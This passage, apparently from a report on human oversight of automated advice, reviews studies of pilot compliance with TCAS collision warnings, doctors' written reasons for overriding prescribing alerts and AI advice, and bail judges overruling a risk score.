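For a long time, nobody had a reliable figure for how often pilots obeyed. Estimates of the share of advisories they did not follow ranged from 1% to 35%, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours but only 1,256 initial resolution advisories, or about one for every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive about one a decade.

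Of these advisories, 1,176 lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond. The radar data lacked the detail needed to score 144 of them. Pilots had correctly followed 38% of the rest after eight seconds, according to the stricter of two scoring methods. They had responded too weakly or not at all to 24%, moved faster than necessary in 5%, and flown in the opposite direction in 34%.

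The last figure is alarming and widely repeated, but most of the pilots included in it probably did not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international associations of controllers and pilots, says that 34% did.

The stricter method, Method A, uses only the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then slows the climb at the expected rate of about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, she is still climbing at about 950 feet per minute. Method A does not count her as following the advisory, although she responded exactly as the designers of TCAS assumed she would. If she reacts a little late, the method can class her as flying in the opposite direction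 because the aircraft is still climbing.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added Method B, which allows for the initial speed, the reaction time and the limits of gentle acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Response | A, 8 seconds | A, 12 seconds | A, 16 seconds | B, 8 seconds | B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
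| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak or none | 24% | 17% | 11% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 20% | 4% | 11% |

The later columns leave out advisories that had already ended, so they do not follow exactly the same group of pilots. Even so, the share of opposite responses under Method A falls by about two thirds between 8 and 16 seconds, which suggests that many pilots were slow to obey and few were defiant. Michalski and Drozdowski also think Method A may count too many responses as opposite, and want data from the aircraft to settle the question.

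Even under Method B, compliance was poor for advisories to climb or descend, which are more urgent than those to level off. Pilots correctly followed at most about a third of them, whichever method and moment one uses to judge the response. Slow reactions do not explain all of this. Under Method B, 35 pilots had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds. Four seconds later, the advisory had ended for 13 of them. Of the remaining 22 pilots, 20 had still not responded and two were moving the wrong way.

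Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a higher figure, with crews reacting correctly to 58.7% of advisories. This figure comes from the April 2021 edition of the same study and closely matches the Method B result for airlines alone, so it does not show that pilots improved. Business jet crews did worse, at 40%.

### Whether pilots had good reasons

Radar cannot show whether a pilot who did not follow an advisory was right. It records the aircraft's height about every four seconds, but not what the crew saw through the window or whether a stall warning was sounding. On radar, a pilot who stayed level to avoid a stall would look the same as one who was not paying attention. The study did not examine pilots' reasons.

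Some of the permitted reasons, however, cannot explain much of the noncompliance. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots correctly followed only eight of the 26 descend advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, by Method A. Pilots at that height over Europe have no terrain to avoid, and a descent does not demand extra engine power. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too, contrary to the common belief that pilots ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can more easily see the other aircraft.

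A more sympathetic explanation applies to advisories to level off, which made up 65% of the total. TCAS has no data on the altitude the controller has assigned. If an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flies 1,000 feet above that, the system may predict a collision even though the pilot is about to level off. Many in the industry think pilots then wait to respond until they reach the assigned altitude. These pilots have information that TCAS lacks, which is normally the best case for an override. But they cannot be sure that the controller has assigned safe altitudes or that the other crew will keep to theirs, and TCAS exists to protect them when either assumption fails.

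Data on how far apart aircraft passed give some support to the rule. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. After climb advisories, pilots who obeyed passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 297 feet for those who did not respond. After descend advisories, the averages were 393 and 250 feet. But only two of the pilots included had obeyed a climb advisory, and only five a descend advisory. The 1,000-foot limit also excludes pilots who obeyed and achieved a greater vertical separation, so the figures may understate the benefit of obeying.

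When advisories told pilots to level off from a climb, those Method A classes as flying opposite to the advisory even had the greatest average distance from the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski warn against concluding that disobedience is safer. Many of these pilots levelled off late, and the aircraft often came closest long after the advisory. A true override audit, of the kind researchers have attempted for bail judges, would need to estimate what would have happened if each pilot had obeyed.

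Pilots can also avoid the rule by setting TCAS to give traffic advisories only. This is proper after an engine failure, for instance, but it removes resolution advisories until someone changes the setting back. Over two weeks, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes in this mode above about 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected it by mistake. Another 1.4% of flights had TCAS switched off, out of service or not installed.

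### Reports, recordings and emergency authority

Airlines can learn much more than radar operators, because their aircraft record every flight in detail. Under IATA's guidance, an analyst looks for resolution advisories in the recordings and checks whether the crew filed a report, how quickly they responded and whether they reached the right vertical speed. Because advisories are rare, the analyst should examine every one. A safety manager can then replay an animation of the flight with both pilots and arrange simulator training if they need it. If the crew has not filed a report, a designated gatekeeper contacts the pilots confidentially and asks for one.

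This combines a justification requirement with an audit. The recording shows what the pilots did and can confirm that a terrain warning sounded, while their account can explain why they did it. Pilots should report every advisory, whether or not they followed it, so they can't avoid paperwork by obeying, and an analyst can notice when a report is missing. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works because legal, commercial and practical obstacles keep most of the recordings inside the airlines.

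American law gives pilots a much broader power in emergencies generally. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may depart from any of the general flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. She must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report only if it asks for one.

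The broad rule suits unforeseen emergencies, such as a fire that forces a pilot to ignore her assigned route, because lawmakers could not list in advance every good reason to depart from the rules. The designers of TCAS dealt with one kind of emergency, so they could work out beforehand which manoeuvres would make it worse. An institution that oversees AI could likewise set fixed grounds for overruling the system in situations the institution has studied, and allow wider discretion elsewhere.

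The two rules overlap. The TCAS manufacturer's guide in use in 2002 told pilots to follow an advisory even against a controller's clearance, unless they invoked "Emergency Pilot Authority", so a pilot could avoid the strict rule by appealing to the looser one. FAA guidance from 2001, which the BFU quotes, said that a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". But if pilots write reports only on request, they may leave no written reason for many deviations, and nobody can calculate how often those deviations were justified.

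### What a strict rule achieves when many pilots break it

Few pilots move against an advisory, but many respond too slowly or fall short of the required speed. Under Method B, only 1% moved against the advisory, and even for climb and descend advisories the share was about 3% after eight seconds. Moving the wrong way is the one error that can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre. A weak climb is still useful because it adds some distance between the aircraft.

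The rule also settles whether pilots should follow the controller or the machine when the two disagree. The Tupolev's crew spent several of the last seconds before the collision on that question. A crew today should already know the answer, and its controller should know to stop giving instructions after hearing about the advisory. The rule may have prevented other collisions, but the radar study has no comparable figures from before 2002, so it can't show whether the rule changed pilots' behaviour.

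The remaining disobedience is still serious for the competence objection. A pilot who ignores an advisory without a good reason endangers the people in the other aircraft as well as her own passengers. The rule forbids her decision but does not prevent it, and an airline that never examines its recordings will not find out. A strict rule satisfies the competence principle only to the extent that training, monitoring and equipment make people follow it.

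Reducing needless advisories could also help, because pilots have less reason to obey a system that often warns them about aircraft they would have missed anyway. IATA recommends climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before the assigned altitude. Airbus has automated this step, so that after a traffic advisory its aircraft can reduce their climb or descent rate earlier as they approach the assigned altitude, which often makes a resolution advisory unnecessary.

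TCAS II uses hand-written rules to decide when to warn pilots. Its intended successor, ACAS Xa, instead looks up advisories in a table that engineers optimised in advance using a probabilistic model of the airspace. Pilots will see and hear almost the same advisories as before, but sometimes at unexpected moments. They may find it harder to guess why the system has warned them, which would make a rule that lets them disobey whenever a warning seems odd more dangerous.

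### Letting the autopilot respond

With most equipment, a pilot who receives a resolution advisory has to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. The *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot because pilots' responses often differ from those TCAS is designed for. Airbus already offers this. A traffic advisory arms the function, and a resolution advisory makes the autopilot climb, descend or level off at the right speed. The crew monitors the manoeuvre and can take over at any time.

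The change resembles the Patriot's move from semi-automatic to automatic mode, because the aircraft now follows the advisory if the crew does nothing. Doing nothing was deadly when the Patriot's classification was wrong, but here it should usually be safe, because the manoeuvre is gentle and the system is usually right. The function also addresses the faults that Method B found most often, which were weak responses and no response. Under IATA's guidance, the pilot must still disconnect the autopilot if it fails to hold the speed that TCAS requires. She does this to carry out the advisory, so she only has to judge whether the autopilot is holding that speed, which is a narrower and easier judgement than whether the advisory is right.

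Airbus examined more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. The figure is encouraging, but it measures crews' trust in the function, not whether each manoeuvre was correct. Crews that disconnected the autopilot may have obeyed the advisory by hand. Airbus sells the function and does not say how many advisories the percentage is based on. Only slightly more than 30% of the A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the function active when Airbus counted, though many others had the necessary equipment.

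An automatic response would not necessarily have saved the aircraft at Überlingen. In the same second that TCAS issued its climb advisory, the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control to follow the controller's order. Pilots who can disconnect an automatic response still need to know that the advisory takes precedence over the controller's order.

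## Prescribing in hospitals and clinics: written reasons for overruling a warning

Doctors who override a drug warning usually have to give a reason before the computer will accept the prescription, whereas pilots who refuse a TCAS collision warning explain it after the flight. Hospitals have stored millions of the doctors' reasons, and researchers have compared some of them with patients' records, so prescribing offers unusually direct evidence of what requiring a reason does. Most of the drug warnings come from fixed rules, not modern AI. They are also wrong far more often than TCAS, so in many cases the doctor is the better judge. The competence principle applies to doctors, as it does to pilots, only by analogy.

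### How a prescribing system warns

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines and test results. It may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that the drug interacts with another the patient takes, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the drug-interaction warning system in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The system had about 5,000 rules and sorted its warnings into three levels. If an interaction could kill the patient, the doctor had to discontinue one of the drugs before going on. If it was likely to cause serious injury, she could cancel the order or override the warning. To override it, she had to choose a reason from a menu: she would monitor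 the patient, she would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, there was no reasonable alternative, or "other", with a box for an explanation. Warnings about milder interactions appeared on the screen without interrupting her.

A copilot who calls for a go-around stops a landing, whereas a doctor who overrides a warning goes ahead with a prescription that the warning was meant to stop. Wrongly overriding the warning may cause the patient the harm it described, while wrongly following it leaves him without a drug he needs.

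### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million warnings at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the system issued more than three warnings for every drug ordered. Four fifths of all warnings concerned duplicate drugs. A doctor could trigger several of these by prescribing tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots.

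Allergy warnings can be just as crude. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 warnings from one year at an Alabama hospital. Fewer than 10% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were about related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, often after the hospital had recorded the allergy. Doctors overrode 98.9% of the warnings.

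With so many false alarms, a high override rate does not show that doctors are incompetent. If 80 of 100 warnings are false, a perfect doctor overrides those 80. Override precision, the share of overrides that are correct, can be high even if a doctor never reads the warnings, so it is not enough to establish competence. A doctor who dismisses all 100 unread has a precision of 80% but misses all 20 genuine warnings.

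In Alabama, doctors overrode serious or well-founded allergy warnings almost as often as the rest. They overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. They also overrode 98.9% of warnings when the patient had received the drug before, and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of this. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could perhaps suppress more than half of its allergy warnings safely, but they also say its doctors may override most warnings out of habit. This is the danger of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings begin to ignore the important ones too.

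### How reviewers judge an override

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, mostly of hospitals. Doctors overrode 46% to 96% of warnings, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Both figures varied with the type of warning.

| Subject of the warning | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
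|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are so wide that an average would mean little. Even among the four studies set in intensive care units, the share of interaction-warning overrides judged appropriate was 0% in one and 82% in another. The range for kidney warnings also omits a study, listed elsewhere in the review, in which only 12% of overrides were appropriate.

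In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors compared each override with criteria they had drawn up from guidelines and earlier research. They approved it if the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and the patient's chart and the guidelines supported it. For a dose warning, for example, acceptable reasons included "will monitor as recommended" and "patient has already tolerated".

Reviewers in the same study usually agreed with each other, but reviewers who share bad criteria can agree and still be wrong. Relying on the stated reason makes such errors more likely, because a doctor may win approval for an override by promising to monitor a patient and then never do so, or by clicking on an acceptable reason in a menu without thinking.

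A doctor can also be right to override a warning when the software has made no mistake. Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists assess 307 overridden warnings. The pharmacists found that 246 had appeared in accordance with the system's rules, and that doctors had been right to override 244. In at least 183 cases, therefore, the software correctly applied a rule that did not suit the patient, and the doctor was right to override the warning.

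The reviewers' judgements seem related to patient safety. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly's review examined patient harm, but all five reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite research that found a sixfold increase in risk. Even so, auditors who check only the stated reason can't tell whether the doctor acted on it.

### Promises to monitor

Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors did what they had promised. The practices in their study had already removed many false alarms from the system, and prescribers accepted 40% of its interaction warnings. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and judged 158 (32%) inappropriate. In 45 of the 158, the drugs together could have caused a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and in 34 they could have caused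 serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the share of inappropriate overrides may be higher than in the practices as a whole.

"Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason, given for 218 of the 496 overrides. To check whether the monitoring took place, the researchers examined patients' charts in 121 cases where they had judged the override appropriate. They looked for the right test within a set period, such as three weeks for a clotting test in a patient on warfarin. Prescribers had ordered it in only 43 cases, or 36%. Prescribers who had said they would adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases.

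The researchers initially judged 338 overrides appropriate, and found that the prescriber had taken the necessary action in 214 of them. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the share of appropriate overrides from 68% to 43%.

The missing tests do not prove that the prescribers were dishonest. A doctor can intend to order a test and then forget, or she can choose the reason that gets her past the warning fastest. The software let her order a test when she overrode the warning, so inconvenience is a poor excuse. Staff physicians, the more experienced prescribers, did no better. They accounted for 61% of the cases without the necessary action but only 31% of those with it.

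Prescribers chose "other" without an explanation 80 times, and the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of these. An auditor who read only the menu choices would have misjudged many of these prescribers, who apparently had a reason, as well as the many who gave a good reason but did not act on it.

### How accurate the recorded reasons are

Many of the reasons doctors gave in Riyadh contained no information. For 43% of overridden warnings, they chose "physician approved override", which records only that a doctor overrode the warning. For another 38%, they chose an option stating that they had selected no reason. They typed their own reason in fewer than 1% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

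In Alabama, the most common reason for overriding an allergy warning was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", with no detail about the precautions. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often knew when a false alarm was coming and would pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. So a doctor may have sound grounds for overriding, perhaps because the patient took the same drug last week, and still record a useless reason.

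Mandatory reasons can be accurate, however. *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field* (Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues, 2023) studied a Chicago medical centre that required doctors to state the infection they were treating whenever they prescribed an antibiotic to an outpatient. In a random sample of 350 prescriptions, the stated infection matched the patient's chart 92.5% of the time. Half of the 16 clear errors were confusions between urinary and genital infections, and the centre then reworded the menu to prevent this mistake.

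This question is easier to answer honestly than a demand to justify an override. The doctor already knows what she is treating, and the question appears for every antibiotic, so it does not imply that she has done anything wrong. With an override menu, she has to defend a decision she has already made. The 92.5% figure measures only whether the reason matched the chart, not whether the diagnosis was right or the patient needed an antibiotic.

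Doctors may also avoid writing down reasons that would look bad. Brown, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing*, examined records from 2018 and 2019 of 2,298 antibiotic prescriptions written without a clinic visit or an infection code. They found a reason somewhere in the patient's record for 92%. They asked prescribers about 160 of the others and received answers about 62. Of these 62 prescriptions, 19% were for a member of the prescriber's own family, which professional guidance strongly discourages. They judged 27% of the 62 inappropriate and 34% probably appropriate. The prescribers who did not answer may well have had worse reasons. Brown and colleagues argue that health systems should consider requiring a reason for every antibiotic.

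### Antibiotics and a reason that colleagues can read

American researchers ran trials to test whether doctors prescribe differently for colds, flu and acute bronchitis when they know that colleagues can read their reasons. Viruses usually cause these illnesses and antibiotics do not cure them, but doctors often prescribe antibiotics anyway, which exposes patients to side effects and helps resistant bacteria spread. The standard in these trials was a written guideline, so they are evidence about requiring doctors to give reasons but not about how doctors respond to AI.

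*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the method, which the researchers called accountable justification. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, a prompt summarised the guideline. If she still wanted to prescribe, she had to tick a box and write her reason in her own words. The prompt told her that her reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If she wrote nothing, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, she did not have to write anything. The prompt did not appear for patients with certain chronic conditions that made the guideline less likely to apply.

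Persell and colleagues expected this to work in several ways. The prompt reminded doctors what the profession recommends, and doctors knew that colleagues could read their reasons and judge them. Following the guideline was also easier, because only doctors who departed from it had to write anything. The reminder and the possibility of being judged might make a doctor reconsider her decision, but the extra work could discourage her from departing from the guideline even when she had a good reason. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, classify accountable justification among the methods that work by changing how much effort an option takes.

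A pilot trial found no benefit from the justification prompt. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic to different combinations of three measures: the prompt, a list of alternatives to antibiotics, and monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the clinic's best performers. The rate of antibiotic prescribing for illnesses that did not call for it fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians who received the prompt, and from 29.4% to 5.9% among the others. After adjustment for earlier prescribing and the other measures, the odds of an unnecessary antibiotic were almost identical with and without the prompt.

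The pilot could easily have missed a real effect. Its margin of error included both a halving and a doubling of the odds. All the clinicians had completed a course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching them. Clinicians in different groups also worked together and could have influenced each other. Prescribing fell so far in every group that the prompt had little room to reduce it further.

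The larger trial avoided some of these problems by assigning whole practices to each measure. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. In the results, published in 2016, inappropriate prescribing fell by about 7 percentage points more with the justification prompt than without it, or roughly one fewer antibiotic prescription for every 14 such visits. The emails comparing clinicians with their peers also reduced inappropriate prescribing.

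The prompts' effect faded after the researchers removed them. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates over the next 12 months.

| Measure that practices had used | Inappropriate prescribing when the measures ended | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
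| List of alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The practices that had used written justification no longer differed reliably from those that had used no intervention, but the practices that had used peer comparison were still doing better. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' suggestion that clinicians who received the comparisons came to see careful prescribing as part of their professional self-image, while the justifications depended on the prompts. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up study, said that clinics might keep the measures permanently because they cost little.

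The relapse suggests that doctors did not learn to judge these cases better from 18 months of writing reasons. But a justification requirement can work without improving their judgment, as long as it stays in place. It is less clear whether doctors would still take the prompt seriously after several years, once it had become as familiar as an allergy warning.

The trial also could not show whether doctors became better at telling good exceptions from bad ones. It counted only visits where the guideline advised against antibiotics, and it left out many patients with conditions that might justify prescribing them. Nearly every override therefore counted as a mistake, so anything that discouraged overriding would have looked like an improvement.

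### A nearly unbreakable block

A trial in Philadelphia tested a much stronger deterrent, with a more troubling result. Strom and Schinnar, who published the trial with colleagues in 2010, describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). Patients who take warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, are much more likely to bleed. At the time, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

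The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident doctors, either to keep this arrangement or to face what they called a nearly hard stop. When a clinician in the second group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To get around the block, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

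The block changed behaviour far more than the phone calls did. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the phone-call group that would have triggered a block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then weakened steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

But four patients in the group with the block did not get treatment when they needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no sign in the records that the delays had caused an infection or a blood clot, but the ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial after six months. Four delays is also a large number given that the alerts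 had concerned only 52 patients.

According to Penn Medicine, the same board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

The trial did not establish whether the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that this would require checking how many patients who received both drugs bled, and weighing that against the delays. Their measure of success also counted every reordered drug as a failure, though some patients need both. About 300 patients a year were still receiving the combination at the two hospitals, and Strom acknowledged that this was sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV.

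Like the rule for collision warnings, the block allowed overrides only on a short list of grounds. But patients vary more than aircraft do, so good exceptions are harder to foresee. Two of the four patients needed warfarin urgently, a reason the message did not mention. A doctor could get past the antibiotic prompt by stating any reason in a sentence, but to get past the block she had to persuade someone else or fit her patient into the one exception the software recognised.

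### Rejecting a medical AI's advice

Recent studies of AI advice have focused on how well people choose which advice to reject. They do not compare doctors who must write a reason with doctors who need not, but they can help predict what requiring a reason would do, because the requirement's value depends on how often rejections are mistaken.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI system's recommendation. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its advice in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected its advice, they were right in only 33. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, so always accepting its advice would not necessarily have been better.

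Discouraging these clinicians from rejecting the AI's advice might well have improved their diagnoses, but not equally. When they rejected it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in only 8 of 48. A hospital could therefore reasonably set stricter requirements for junior doctors who want to overrule the system, and some might want a second doctor to agree.

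Physicians also accept advice they should reject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested CORA, an assistant built on the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their correct answer about 35% of the time. Physicians who thought the advice had good citations were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Having to write a reason for disagreeing would probably make a well-cited mistake even harder to resist.

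*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a design change can alter how often people override an AI without making them better at choosing when to do so. The experiment compared different ways of breaking AI advice down for users. From the first design to the last, the share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 68% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 44% to 35%. Because participants agreed with the AI more often and it was right about three times in four, their overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, but following it every time would have given 75%. If requiring a written reason only makes people agree more often, it will appear to work wherever the AI is usually right, but it will also prevent some of the overrides that catch the AI's mistakes.

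Those mistakes may then be harder to discover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as very or slightly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment results gave the physicians enough evidence to learn that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn this when it contradicted the AI. An institution that discourages disagreement would make such errors even harder for physicians to recognize.

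Doctors already have reasons to defer to an AI warning they disagree with. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who believes a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she agrees with the AI, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. She also bears the consequences if the AI turns out to be right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A written reason could help a doctor defend herself in court, but it would also show the patient's lawyers exactly where she had departed from the AI's advice.

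Part of this imbalance is avoidable. Pilots should report even the collision advisories they obey. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to explain a random sample of the AI recommendations they accept. Doctors would then have less reason to agree just to save time, and auditors could see whether doctors who accepted a recommendation had thought about the patient.

### When a written reason improves the decision

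A required reason is most likely to improve a decision when it makes the doctor look up a fact that could change her mind. "Patient tolerated before" is useful if she has to enter the date of the last dose, because she may find that the patient never took the drug. The antibiotic prompts had a similar advantage, because they stated the guideline before asking for a reason, and a doctor who could not think of an exception was free to cancel the order. In either case, a doctor can still give a reason without thinking.

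When a doctor overrules a warning by promising to monitor the patient, the software could order the test unless she declines it and remind her if no result arrives, rather than just record the promise. The hospital would then not have to rely on promises like those of the 64% of prescribers in Slight's sample who said they would monitor the patient but did not order the test in time.

If requiring a written reason only makes overriding more tedious, its effect depends on how many of the overrides were appropriate to begin with. If the requirement had prevented a random half of the 496 overrides in that sample, it would have stopped about 79 inappropriate ones and 169 appropriate ones. This would be worthwhile only if an inappropriate override did more than about twice as much harm as wrongly obeying a warning. For antibiotics against the common cold, where almost every override is a mistake,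 the same requirement does good even if nobody reads the reasons. Before introducing the requirement, a hospital therefore needs to estimate what share of overrides are appropriate without relying on the reasons doctors give.

Doctors start answering warnings out of habit when the warnings are frequent and usually false, and when the system accepts any answer. The doctors in Riyadh and Alabama faced all of these conditions, and many of them chose whatever made the warning disappear. Adding more required fields would probably produce more meaningless entries like "Gjgfh". Removing the poor warnings should help more, though Slight's findings show that doctors can give unreliable reasons even when a system produces relatively few false alarms.

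A written reason is often the only record of how a doctor reached her decision. But a careless doctor can choose the same menu option as a careful one, so the option is almost no evidence of competence. A specific reason, such as a test result or the date of an earlier dose, is better evidence because someone else can check it against the chart. Hospitals could check the reasons for a random sample of overrides and show doctors how often the chart supports them, as the antibiotic researchers did with prescribing rates.

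## Bail judges: measuring whether overrides are accurate

A hospital can use the patient's chart to check a doctor's reason for overriding a warning. Checking a judge who jails someone against a computer's advice is harder, because the auditor has to work out what that person would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) describes a way to estimate this for a whole court. Unlike doctors and pilots, bail judges fall directly under the competence principle. The tool they could overrule was a simple points system, not modern AI. Most of the detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper, whose main results the published article repeats.

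### The court and its risk score

The study covers 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age, earlier arrests and convictions, and pending charges. It turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining defendants whose new-arrest score is 6, about 16% of the total, and releasing the rest.

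The judges saw the scores and some facts that the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. They could overrule the tool for any reason and did so in 18% of cases.

| | Defendant released | Defendant detained |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 28,208 | 3,784 |
| Tool recommended detention | 3,142 | 2,721 |

The law gave these judges a single aim, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The judges could not detain anyone as a punishment. This makes an accurate decision unusually easy to define. But the judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants at length might learn more that is missing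 from the tool's data, and override it more accurately.

### What a detained defendant would have done

When a judge releases a defendant and the police arrest him again, the court has a record of it, but nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Guessing does not solve this problem because the result depends too much on the guess. If none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, 98% of the judges did worse than the tool, but if all of them would have, none of the judges did.

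Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to compare judges. About 60 judges worked rotating shifts around the clock, so a defendant's judge depended largely on when and where the police arrested him. Judges on comparable shifts therefore faced similar defendants, but the share they released ranged from about 70% to more than 95%.

This variation lets researchers estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants whose risk scores fall below some cutoff, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90% of such defendants, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so 14% is an estimate for the whole group, including the people the judges detained. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of all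 62 judges and estimated misconduct rates of 13.8% for the defendants the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The lines did not have to extend far beyond the data, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

They then repeated the estimate for many cutoffs. To release a given share of defendants, the tool would release everyone below the matching cutoff, so the results show how much misconduct it would allow at each release rate.

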